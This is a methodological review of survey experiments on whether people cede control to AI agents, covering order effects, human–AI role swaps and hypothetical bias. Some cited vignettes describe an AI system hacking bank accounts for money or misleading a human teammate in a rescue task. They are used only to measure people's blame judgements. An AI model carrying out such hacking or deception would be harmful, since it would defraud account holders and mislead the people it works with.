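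Experienced water operators may not be equally susceptible, because they learn whether a main had burst, whereas philosophers never find out whether their answer to a trolley problem was right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback may reduce such biases better than reflection does. Still, the result undermines the common reassurance that a questionnaire is safe from them because the respondents are professionals and took their time.

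### Order in studies of AI agents

Trolley problems and questions about child-rearing are very different from decisions about ceding control to AI agents, so direct tests would be much more informative. The three recent studies that come closest did not set out to measure how order affects willingness to cede control. Kühne and colleagues randomised the order of their two hospital vignettes, but they were studying which features of the AI matter. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help, to study how people used the help and what they gained from it. Wheeler and colleagues used one fixed order for everyone.

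Surveys that randomize the order of their scenarios already have the data to test for order effects. About half of the 3,030 people in the German survey read the diagnosis vignette first. Comparing their ratings with those of people who read it second would probably reveal any shift larger than about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. Anyone repeating such a survey could add this comparison without collecting extra data.

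Agents also raise a question about order that trolley problems don't, because an agent has a track record. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans. That research compares people who saw a mistake with people who didn't, so it doesn't test whether the timing of the mistake matters. A researcher could test this by showing all respondents ten of the valve agent's past alarms, nine of them correct, before they answer the valve item. Half would see the mistake second, and the rest would see it ninth.

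The theories predict different results. An early mistake might affect how people interpret the eight correct alarms that follow, as early items on a list can set the standard for later ones. A late mistake would be freshest in their memory. People may also have a sensible reason to care about timing, since a recent mistake may mean that the agent is getting worse, while an early one followed by eight successes may mean that somebody has fixed it. The researcher can rule out that inference by telling respondents that the agent hasn't changed and that the alarms appear in random order. If timing still matters, it is an order effect like the others. A vignette that only reports "right in 95 of its last 100 alarms" avoids the problem, but an operator who has worked with the agent will have seen its mistakes in a particular order.

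### Counterbalancing and its limits

A computer can easily remedy option-order effects by showing each respondent the options in a random order and recording that order. Holbrook and colleagues recommend this for all surveys and say that most survey organisations don't do it. If the options form a scale, from "the agent only advises" to "the agent acts alone", it makes more sense to reverse the list for half of the respondents, because shuffling it would confuse them.

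Ordering scenarios takes more planning, because four scenarios have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Researchers therefore often use a Latin square, a small set of orders in which every scenario appears once in every position. The simplest one starts with A, B, C, D and moves the first letter to the end to make each new order. This balances position but does little about carry-over from one scenario to the next, since B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. In the square below, each row is the order for one group of respondents, and every scenario also comes straight after every other exactly once.

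| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Averaging over such a square gives a fair estimate of how people answer a scenario in a mixed series, but they may answer quite differently when they see the scenario alone. In the pilot study by Wiegmann and colleagues, 15% of the 20 people who judged only the switch scenario disagreed with diverting the trolley. In the main experiment, 32% or 68% disagreed, depending on the order, which averages to 50%. Balancing works when the influences cancel out, but when disapproval carries over and approval doesn't, the average shifts towards disapproval.

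Analysing only each person's first answer avoids carry-over, because nothing in the series came before it, but it makes the estimates less precise. In the valve questionnaire, the margin of error on the overall percentage was about 3.3 points with all 2,700 answers from the 300 respondents, and it is 5.7 with the 300 first answers alone. The margin for the comparison between hospital and warehouses grows much more, from about 3.3 points to 11.3, because it no longer compares each person with themselves. First answers are more trustworthy if an operator will face such a disagreement once in a career. If disagreements come several times a shift, the later answers may be closer to the real situation, where earlier decisions may also influence later ones.

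Reporting each order separately adds only a line to a table, and it would let readers of the invented study see both the 58% and the 46%. In a small study the two orders will often differ by several points by chance, so readers will need to consider the margins of error.

None of this helps much in interpreting a single respondent's answer. The simplest account of the invented figures is that 46% of people would let the decision stand in either order, 42% would override it in either order, and 12% would choose whichever option came first. Averaging the two orders splits the 12% evenly between the answers, which removes the bias from the percentage. But of the 116 people who chose "let it stand" when it came first, about 24 would have chosen "override it" if the order had been reversed, and the data don't show which 24. If some people are drawn to the last option instead, even more answers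 are unreliable. Krosnick and Alwin likewise point out that randomising their list of 13 qualities would turn the order effect into random error but leave each person's answer distorted.

Order effects are a problem when a researcher uses individuals' answers, for example to see whether operators who tick "override it" later do so in a simulator. Some of the ticks reflect only the layout of the screen, which weakens any relationship between the answers and later behaviour. Asking the same people again at the end of the questionnaire, with the options swapped, would reveal some of these ticks, but some people would remember their first answer and repeat it.

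## Experiments that swap the roles of human and AI

Shuffling options and scenarios can't fix a problem within a scenario. In the valve item, the agent's choice is always to shut the valve, and the operator's is always to leave it open. A respondent who is nervous about cutting off water will therefore give the same answer as one who doesn't want software to overrule people. A role swap separates these two reasons by adding a second version of the scenario in which the human and the AI trade roles and everything else stays the same.

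The valve item needs two definite proposals before anyone can exchange them:

> A sensor at a water utility reports a burst pipe. The duty operator plans to lower the pressure and send a crew to look. An AI agent plans to shut the main valve at once, which would cut off a hospital's water. Which one decision should take effect, the operator's or the agent's?

Half of the respondents read this version. The other half read that the agent wants to send a crew and the operator wants to shut the valve. Suppose that 70% side with the operator when he proposes the cautious act, and 50% when he proposes the risky one. Let h be the pull towards the human and c the pull towards caution, both in percentage points away from an even split:

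- Operator cautious: 50 + h + c = 70
- Operator risky: 50 + h − c = 50

Adding the equations gives h = 10, and subtracting them gives c = 10. A researcher who ran only the first version would report a 20-point preference for the human, although half of it is a preference for caution, and one who ran only the second would report that people don't care who decides. If 200 people read each version, the margin of error on each 10-point estimate is about 5 points.

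These figures still don't show how many people would back the operator whatever he proposed. They would be 70% and 50% if 20% of people always sided with the operator, 50% always chose caution and 30% always wanted the valve shut. They would also be 70% and 50% if 50% always sided with the operator, 20% always chose caution and 30% always sided with the agent. Showing each person both versions would distinguish these two cases, but their first answer may influence their second.

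### A bank robbery with the parts exchanged

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, swapped the roles of human and AI in a story about a crime. In every version, somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Either a user named Henry Brown or a widely used AI system gives an instruction, and the other does the hacking.

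Carro and Lagnado also varied how specific the instruction was. In the low-agency condition, the instruction is to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the medium-agency condition, it is only to "generate money quickly", and the recipient decides to hack the bank. Brown gives the instruction in the original versions, and the AI gives it in the swapped ones.

The participants, recruited from the UK and the US through Prolific, each read one version. About 55 people read each original version, 78 read the swapped low-agency version, and 82 read the swapped medium-agency version. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

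| Version | Who hacked | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low agency, original | AI | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Low agency, swapped | Human | 84.4 | 56.3 | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| Medium agency, original | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Medium agency, swapped | Human | 92.7 | 27.4 | 93.9 | 25.9 |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages from its tables for the swapped versions, such as 92.2 and 25.3 for causality in the last row. The statistical tests in the text also imply four more people in each group than the tables do, so the two sets of figures probably come from different stages of data cleaning. None of the differences affects the conclusions.

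Under low agency, participants saw the human as the main cause, whichever role the human had. Under medium agency, they saw whoever did the hacking as the main cause. From the original medium-agency version alone, a reader would conclude that people blame AI more than humans. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, with 50 people, used almost exactly that version, and the AI scored 80.4 for causality against 42.2 for the user.

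The swap reverses this conclusion. In the same role, the human always scores higher than the AI. Averaged over the two roles, the human's causality score is 24 points higher under low agency and 18 points higher under medium agency. Doing the hacking instead of giving the instruction adds 4 points under low agency and 47 under medium agency. The AI's high score in the original medium-agency version therefore came from its role, and a human in that role would have scored even higher.

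Carro and Lagnado explain the pattern by perceived autonomy. People may think of an AI that carries out an explicit order as a tool, whereas a human could refuse the same order. The explanation fits the data, but the study didn't measure perceived control. The researchers also recruited the readers of the swapped versions separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to an original or a swapped version. The readers of the swapped versions were older on average (44.9 years, compared with 37.6). Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points, but they might account for part of the smaller gaps.

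This experiment measures blame, not willingness to cede control. Its participants judged a crime that had already happened and were not asked who should have been in charge. The ratings could still matter to someone deciding how to use an agent. Participants gave a blame rating of 86.8 to a user who ordered the hack and 49.7 to one who asked only for money, so people may expect to escape some of the blame if they let the AI choose the means.

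### Two drivers in one car

An agent at the water utility might supervise the operator, or the operator might supervise the agent. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) compares these arrangements in cars. Each car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and can override. In one car, a human drives and a machine watches, much as in Toyota's Guardian system. In another, the machine drives and the human watches, as with Tesla's Autopilot. The study also includes a car with two human drivers and one with two machines.

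Each of the 786 participants in the first experiment read about one of these cars and two crashes that killed a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings, which combine blame and causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the ratings for missed interventions:

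| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Rating of primary | Rating of secondary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The human got more of the blame in both mixed cars, so the difference doesn't come from who was driving and who was supervising. A machine's blame rating was about 68 when it was paired with another machine, but a human partner lowered it to between 53 and 57 for the same behaviour. A human's rating stayed in the seventies with either partner. In bad interventions, where only the secondary driver makes a mistake, participants blamed a human (86.9) and a machine (83.9) about equally.

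The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the first two experiments, the human's rating for missed interventions was about 17 points higher than the machine's. It was 10.7 points higher when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and only 2.6 points higher when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults did. The last two experiments used the same design, so the drop between them is probably due to the different samples. The effect did replicate in the representative sample, as Awad and Levine stress, but a difference of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for their warning that juries will be too lenient with carmakers.

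The earlier version of the paper includes another comparison that is more relevant to overriding. When the machine drove and the human supervised, the human received a blame rating of 86.9 for wrongly overriding a machine that was on a safe course, and 72.7 for failing to override one that was heading for a pedestrian. In a second experiment, the ratings were 83.1 and 70.2. If water operators expect similar judgements, fear of blame will make them more likely to let the agent's decision stand when they are unsure. The comparison exaggerates this effect, because swerving into a pedestrian sounds worse than wrongly reopening a valve.

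### Replacing the partner

A simpler design keeps the human in place and varies whether their teammate is a person or an AI system. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, in four experiments with 1,801 people. The scenarios describe a two-member bank team that processes loan applications. An internal audit finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but does not identify which member made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

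In the first experiment, 302 participants imagined being on the team themselves. They took 47.8 points of the responsibility when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the other three experiments, the gap was 9 to 14 points in the same direction, whether people judged themselves or somebody else. The gap was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information.

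The team with two humans is essential for interpreting these figures. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility (47.8), so a researcher who compared that with an even split would conclude that they were shifting responsibility onto the AI. In fact, they took more responsibility than people with a human partner did. The valve example has the same weakness as the comparison with an even split, because it measures both preferences from 50%. Respondents may think that whoever is on duty should prevail, in which case they might also side with the duty operator against another human.

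Nyilasy and colleagues took several precautions that a valve study could copy. They randomised which end of the slider stood for which team member. They also asked participants how well the team performed, because an AI partner might make the team seem better or worse, and found no reliable difference. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. This is limited evidence that perceived autonomy caused the extra responsibility, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and some may have adjusted the second answer to justify the first.

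The AI never takes the human's place in these experiments, so they can't show whether people would treat an AI in the participant's position the same way. They also measure responsibility for a past mistake, as the hacking study does.

### Misleading a teammate

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, came closer to a swap. They asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine searching a building for earthquake victims as part of a team. The team could often work faster if one member misled the other, for example by reporting that an unsearched area was clear. A human misled a human in one condition (49 people), a robot misled a human in another (50), and a human misled a robot in the third (48). Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the behaviour was fine.

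The first two conditions produced almost identical answers overall. Approval was about 10 points higher when a human misled a robot. For instance, about 60% approved of blocking a robot's path to make it open a door, but people were ambivalent about doing the same to a human. Approval seems to have depended on who was misled, not on who did the misleading.

With about 50 people in each condition, a 10-point difference is imprecise. The survey also measures whether people find misleading a teammate acceptable, not who they think should have the final say. Respondents judged their own imagined behaviour when a human did the misleading, but the robot's when a robot did. They may have been more lenient towards themselves, or less comfortable with their own lies, and either could have hidden a real difference between the first two conditions. The valve item should therefore give respondents the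 same role in both versions, either as the operator or as an outsider.

### Giving control and taking it back

A scenario can also reverse the direction in which control moves. "Would you hand the valve over to the agent?" and "Would you take the valve back from the agent?" offer a choice between the same two arrangements but have different starting points. Bambauer and Risch's respondents tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with, so the two questions will probably get different answers.

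Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023), in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, studied the first direction in a virtual reality driving rig. Conditional automation can do all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver chooses whether to use it. The 68 participants handed over control in 129 (75%) of 172 drives, each about five minutes long. They did so in 82% of drives when they could read a virtual newspaper or play a game on a virtual phone, and in 68% when they had nothing else to do. Without these distractions, they handed over control in 5 of the 10 drives in daytime rain with light traffic.

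These drivers continued with an automated car instead of answering a survey question, though nobody could get hurt and students did about 70% of the drives. A similar question about the water utility would be whether operators hand over control of the valves more readily when they have other alarms to deal with.

The 75% doesn't measure how many drivers would leave the car in control if it had been driving from the start. The first 47 participants also did drives in which they took control back, but Ansar and colleagues analysed only the drives in which participants gave control to the car. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) found that drivers' responses varied more when they chose to take over than when they had to. Most research covers compulsory takeovers, so it probably understates how much people's responses vary when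 overriding is optional.

A valve study could test the effect of direction much as Bambauer and Risch did, by telling half of the respondents that the operator currently controls the valve and the other half that the agent does. All respondents would then choose who should control it from now on.

Control can also switch between a human and a computer partway through an interaction, and people may not notice. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, 24 people each interviewed four virtual characters. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully told them whether a human or a computer would control the character at the start. In two of the interviews, control switched from computer to human or from human to computer after the second of five questions. The participants didn't know this could happen.

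Participants' judgements of who was in control followed what they had heard at the start. Even when they later watched recordings, knowing that a switch was possible, their ratings didn't change significantly after either kind of switch. How much they liked the character did depend on its later behaviour, and they generally liked it more when a human controlled it for longer or towards the end.

A study of 24 people could easily miss a modest change in belief, and the ratings did lean slightly towards the later controller. The computer's part also consisted of clips that the experimenter had recorded from the same scripts, so participants had little difference to notice. Still, the result suggests a risk for vignettes in which control switches between the agent and a human. A respondent who reads that the agent runs the valves, and two sentences later that the operator has taken over, may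 still attribute the next decision to the agent. The text should name whoever is in control at the moment of the disagreement.

### What else a swap changes

Swapping the words "operator" and "agent" leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but respondents make different assumptions about each. They may assume that the agent calculates better, that the operator knows the neighbourhood, or that only the operator could lose his job. The 10-point preference for the human in the valve example includes the effects of all such assumptions.

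Competence is the easiest to check. Awad and colleagues asked people to rate how competent each driver was, before the crash story in one experiment and after it in another. People rated the human and the machine about equally both times, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain why it got less blame. A valve study could state the facts instead, for example that the operator and the agent were each right in 95 of their last 100 disagreements. Stating the facts and also asking for ratings is safer, because some respondents won't believe the stated facts.

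Liability is harder because a machine can't lose its job or pay a fine. In the car experiments, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, and the researchers combined the ratings. Anyone who gave the "machine" a high rating may have been thinking of the manufacturer. Carro and Lagnado found that including the AI's developer lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. A valve scenario could specify that the utility is liable for the consequences of either decision, so that participants don't have to guess who is liable.

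Plausibility is the biggest problem when the two roles suit one party much better than the other. In the original hacking stories, Brown wants money for a political campaign. In the swapped ones, the AI wants money to launch "its own political campaign", and Brown finds the flaws in the bank's security himself. Some participants may have given the AI a low rating because they found an AI candidate absurd. Carro and Lagnado would have done better with a motive that suits either party. Researchers can also ask pilot participants how believable each version is and rewrite the scene until the ratings are close. The two proposals about the burst pipe should pass this test, since either an operator or an agent could make them.

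Adding versions in which both parties are human or both are AI, as Awad and Levine did in their study of cars, helps with all three problems. The invented figures below show what the valve study should find if the preference for the human and the preference for caution simply add together.

| Who wants to send a crew | Who wants to shut the valve | Share choosing the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Agent | 70% |
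| Agent | Operator | 50% |
| Operator | Another operator | 60% |
| Agent | Another agent | 60% |

If 70% chose the crew when two human operators disagreed, the effects would no longer be additive. Between humans, advising caution would add 20 points. Replacing the bold operator with an agent would make no difference, but replacing the cautious one would lower support for the cautious option by 20 points. The preference for the human would then be a reluctance to believe an agent that advises caution, which can't be detected from the original pair of versions.

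People who see both the original and the swapped version will probably guess that the study is about bias against AI, and some will give matching answers to seem fair. The hacking and car studies avoided this by showing each person only one version. A researcher who can't recruit enough people for that can give each person different stories, so that nobody reads the same one twice. For example, one person might read about a valve with a cautious human operator and a drug pump with a cautious AI agent, while another reads the same stories with the roles swapped. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about shows how many guessed.

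Another argument against holding so much fixed is that real operators risk their jobs and real agents don't, so a scenario that removes this difference is unrealistic. Designers who want to predict how the public will react to an actual agent should leave people's ordinary assumptions in place, while researchers who want to know why people prefer the human should remove those assumptions one at a time. Running the swap both with and without the added facts serves both purposes. If most of the preference for the human disappears once the text says that both have the same record and that the utility answers for either, the utility could change people's minds by publishing the agent's record and accepting liability for its decisions.

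## Hypothetical and real choices compared outside AI

A respondent who ticks "let it stand" in the valve item puts no hospital at risk and can't lose a job over the answer. Hypothetical bias is a systematic difference between answers to imagined choices like this one and choices with real consequences. Testing the valve item for this bias would be hard, because water mains rarely burst while an agent and an operator disagree. In other fields, researchers have found or staged real decisions that closely resemble those in a questionnaire, and their comparisons are the best available guide to how well imagined choices predict real ones.

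A questionnaire can be wrong about how often people let an agent's decision stand but right about how much a change in the scenario affects that rate. Suppose 60% of respondents let the decision stand when warehouses lose water and 40% when a hospital does, while the figures for real operators are 90% and 70%. The questionnaire is 30 points too low in both cases, but it gets the 20-point difference right. It could also get all the percentages right and still fail to identify which operators override the agent.

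Levels and effects aren't fully separate, though. In the logistic model for the valve questionnaire, the coefficient that lowers 60% to 40% lowers 90% only to 80%, so a researcher who has the right coefficient but the wrong level will still predict the wrong change in percentage points.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

The most encouraging comparison comes from *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015). Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet listing characteristics of the applicant, such as origin, age, education and language skills. Because the researchers knew what voters had read, they could estimate how much each characteristic raised the share of votes against an applicant.

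In 2014 they showed invented applicants with the same characteristics to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Their main analysis covers respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each respondent made ten decisions in one of five formats. Vignettes described the applicant in a paragraph, and conjoint designs listed the same facts in a table. Respondents saw either one applicant at a time or two. One group that saw two had to choose between them, while all other respondents could accept or reject each applicant.

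The table compares the survey's estimates of 21 effects with the estimates from the real votes.

| Format | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant, text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two applicants, table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
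| The same, answered by students and university staff | 7 | 28 | not possible |

The average gap makes the weaker formats look more accurate than they are. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than comparable Dutch applicants, and most other characteristics had little effect. A format could therefore miss the large effect of origin and still be off by only a few points on average. The single text vignette did this, since none of its estimates for origin differed reliably from zero. It is also the format most like the leaflets, and the one the valve item uses.

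Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats worked better because they kept people's attention. Respondents who saw two applicants spent about 60% longer on the task, and fewer accepted everyone. Accepting everyone makes every effect look smaller, as random answers do. A valve questionnaire could likewise put two situations side by side and ask for a decision on each.

The students and staff did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. If the researchers had used only this convenience sample, they would have missed the penalty, which was the main fact about the votes.

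Even the best format underestimated the failure rate, predicting that 21% of the actual applicants would fail when 37% did. The survey took place more than ten years after the last vote, so attitudes may have changed, though Hainmueller and colleagues cite other surveys in which attitudes stayed fairly stable.

### What employers say and do

In 2005, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian published the best-known comparison unfavourable to hypothetical questions. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, pairs of young men with invented CVs applied for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and some of the CVs showed a drug conviction. In a telephone survey months later, more than 60% of the same employers said they were "somewhat" or "very" likely to hire such a person, whether he was described as black or white. In the real applications, 17% of the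 white men with a record and 5% of the black men with one heard back.

The gap in levels is partly due to study design, because the survey asked about hiring one man considered alone, while the real employers also had an equally qualified applicant without a record. The missing effect of race is harder to explain. White applicants with a record were more than three times as likely to hear back as Black applicants with a record, but the survey showed no such difference.

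People also often cite the study as evidence that an employer's answer didn't predict the same employer's behaviour. Brauer, Day and Hammond show in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* that the data can't settle this. Only 156 employers had both answered the question and received an application, and only 11 of them had called back a man with a criminal record. They calculate that a study like this would detect even a strong link between words and actions only 22% to 66% of the time, depending on how the researcher groups the answers. With groupings other than the original one, the probability that the more willing employers called back more often was between 76% and 81%. That is weak evidence for a link, and it doesn't support the common claim that there is none.

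Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, compared employers' responses to job applications with their answers in a survey. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships to German employers. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to judge eight nearly identical applicants in a survey, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points when employers received the applications, but by only 0.1 points in the survey.

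They expected the survey to match the real applications more closely on a less sensitive feature, a period at university without a degree. This feature raised the probability of an invitation by 2.8 percentage points in the real applications, which could be due to chance, and lowered it by 5 points in the survey. Only 480 employers (16%) completed the survey, but the results still differed when their answers were compared with their own earlier decisions, and when only each employer's first answer was used.

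Employers invited 59% of the applicants in the German survey and 54% of the real ones, although the rates are this close partly by luck, because the survey included some applicants with lower school qualifications. The German survey missed the effects, however, while the Swiss survey got them nearly right but was wrong about the overall level. Questionnaires are therefore only sometimes reliable about effects, despite the common reassurance that they get effects right even when they get levels wrong.

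### Obedience and electric shocks

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments come closest to the question of yielding control. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram described the situation to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2% of people would continue to the highest level. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) did. He later asked 110 people what they would do themselves, and none expected to go to the end. Respondents could easily imagine refusing because no experimenter was there telling them to go on. Researchers have since used robots as the experimenter.

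Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem in a laboratory. Each of 192 students had 20 seconds to decide whether to let a painful shock reach five mice or press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students weren't told this beforehand. Another 83 students only read about the situation. Of those who read about it, 34% said they would not press the button, while 16% of those who faced the choice did not press it.

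All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas. Their ratings predicted the imagined choice about the mice but not the real one, though they did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt when making the real choice. Bostyn et al. concluded that such dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour.

That conclusion goes too far. In a reply to critics, Bostyn (2019) accepted that the two relationships didn't differ significantly and that the study was far too small to test whether they did. The design also favoured the imagined choice, because the students who made it did so after the ten dilemmas, whereas the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. Some of the agreement may therefore be a carry-over effect. The real choice was also not fully real to participants, who were on average 55% certain that no shock would follow.

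In a later experiment with people instead of mice, participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and shocking a third person instead. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early account of this work, covers 438 participants, and *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mainly to spread the harm more evenly. A questionnaire about a single choice would not predict this switch, and operators who disagree with an AI agent several times a shift may balance their decisions similarly.

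### Money

Most research on hypothetical bias comes from economics, where studies usually compare what people say they would pay for something with what others pay when they are actually charged. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 such studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35, and some studies found far larger differences.

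The size of the stake can affect whether hypothetical choices match real ones. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people online to divide £1 with a stranger who had no say. Some were playing for real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and some were told the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave away about 42% on average. With £5 and 308 new participants, people playing for real money gave 31.4%, compared with 41.1% in the hypothetical group and 42.4% in the group with a one-in-ten chance. At £1, giving apparently cost people too little for real money to make a difference.

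A further experiment with 299 people showed that many misunderstand the word "hypothetical". Fewer than 30% of those who read it were sure that no money was involved. The experiment complicates the £5 result, because the group that read "hypothetical" this time gave only £1.64, much closer to the £1.57 from people playing for real money than to the £2.05 from the earlier hypothetical group. Just before this group decided, the researchers had asked them how likely real payment was, which may have made the money seem more real.

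Describing one's preferences in general is a different task from making an imagined choice. In Ellis and Huang (2026), *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An AI model correctly predicted 74% of their later choices when given only the earlier choices, 71% when given only the instructions, and 65% with neither. Both the choices and the instructions could affect people's pay, so the experiment doesn't measure hypothetical bias. It supports asking operators to decide particular cases, as a vignette does, rather than to describe how much control they want to keep. But the advantage is small, and the written instructions worked better for 28% of people.

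### When imagined and real choices agree

The Swiss respondents had voted on real applications before, and they could reject a stranger in a secret ballot without personal consequences. In the comparisons where hypothetical choices matched real ones poorly, people usually had something at stake or someone to answer to, such as £5 they could keep, a firm's time to spend on interviews, or an experimenter giving orders. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives the standard theoretical explanation that intentions guide behaviour less when people have little control or face a high personal risk.

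Apart from payment size, none of these studies varied such conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Topic sensitivity explains less than one might expect. The Swiss survey reproduced discrimination by origin, a sensitive topic, while the German one failed even on an uncontroversial detail of the CV.

The errors in level have a pattern, however. People imagined themselves more welcoming to immigrants, more open to former prisoners, more generous and more defiant of authority than people turned out to be. Even in the mouse study, people avoided directly causing harm more often in imagined choices than in real ones.

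By that pattern, the valve item should overstate whichever answer makes a respondent look good. For many operators that is probably "override it", because it shows they take responsibility, though in a company proud of its new agent it may be the other answer. Asking the public which rule a utility should adopt is much like a Swiss ballot, so the answers may be fairly reliable. An operator's guess about what she would do at night with an alarm sounding is much more like the predictions Milgram collected.

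### Remedies

One remedy is to ask people how sure they are and count only the confident answers. Blumenschein and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias*, offered patients a diabetes programme. Hypothetical purchases exceeded real ones, but the difference disappeared when they counted only people who were "definitely sure". This works for purchases because the bias is towards "yes", so a doubtful "yes" can be treated as a "no". In the valve item nobody knows which answer is inflated, so the same correction could make the result less accurate.

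Another is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. The script didn't remove the bias in the diabetes study. John List (2001) found that it worked in sports card auctions for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers. The warning also tells people which way to adjust their answers, and for the valve item that direction would be a guess.

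Researchers can instead make answers consequential by giving them some chance of affecting what happens. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, found that among people who thought their answers might influence policy, stated choices about a public tree-planting project in Quebec matched paid choices. The one-in-ten chance of payment used by Brañas-Garza and colleagues had no such effect at £5, perhaps because the expected loss was at most 50p.

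When Brañas-Garza and colleagues told people that the money was not real, 70% understood that there would be no payment, compared with 10% when the text only asked them to imagine the situation. The clearer wording reduced confusion but did not remove hypothetical bias, and the people who read it gave the most (£2.03).

Screening out careless or image-conscious respondents seems to help less than hoped. Forster and Neugebauer grouped employers by how long they spent on each applicant, how seriously they took surveys and how much they tended to present themselves favourably. The effect of a Turkish name was close to zero in every group.

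A water utility could make part of its questionnaire consequential by promising, truthfully, to use operators' answers when deciding whether the agent needs approval before shutting a valve. Operators would then have a reason to think hard about the rule, but they would still be guessing what they would do in an alarm. Paid experiments with AI advisers test such guesses more directly.

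## Stated preferences and paid choices about AI advice and delegation

People who say they prefer a colleague's advice to an AI agent's may still change their minds just as readily when the advice comes from the agent. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, people preferred hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic sources, on both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Whether people revised a forecast depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

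### Weight on advice

Researchers usually measure how persuasive advice is by weight on advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Logg and colleagues used it to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people. Suppose the duty operator thinks there is a 40% chance that a main has burst. The agent puts the chance at 80%, and she raises her estimate to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the agent's, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the agent's estimate, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it.

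The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the operator starts at 78% and moves to 82% after seeing the agent's 80%, her weight is 4 / 2 = 2, although she moved only four points. If she starts at 80%, the weight is undefined. Researchers often cap the values at 0 and 1 or drop such cases. Because people's use of advice depends on its distance from their own view, comparing two advisers by weight is fair only if their advice is about equally far from people's first estimates.

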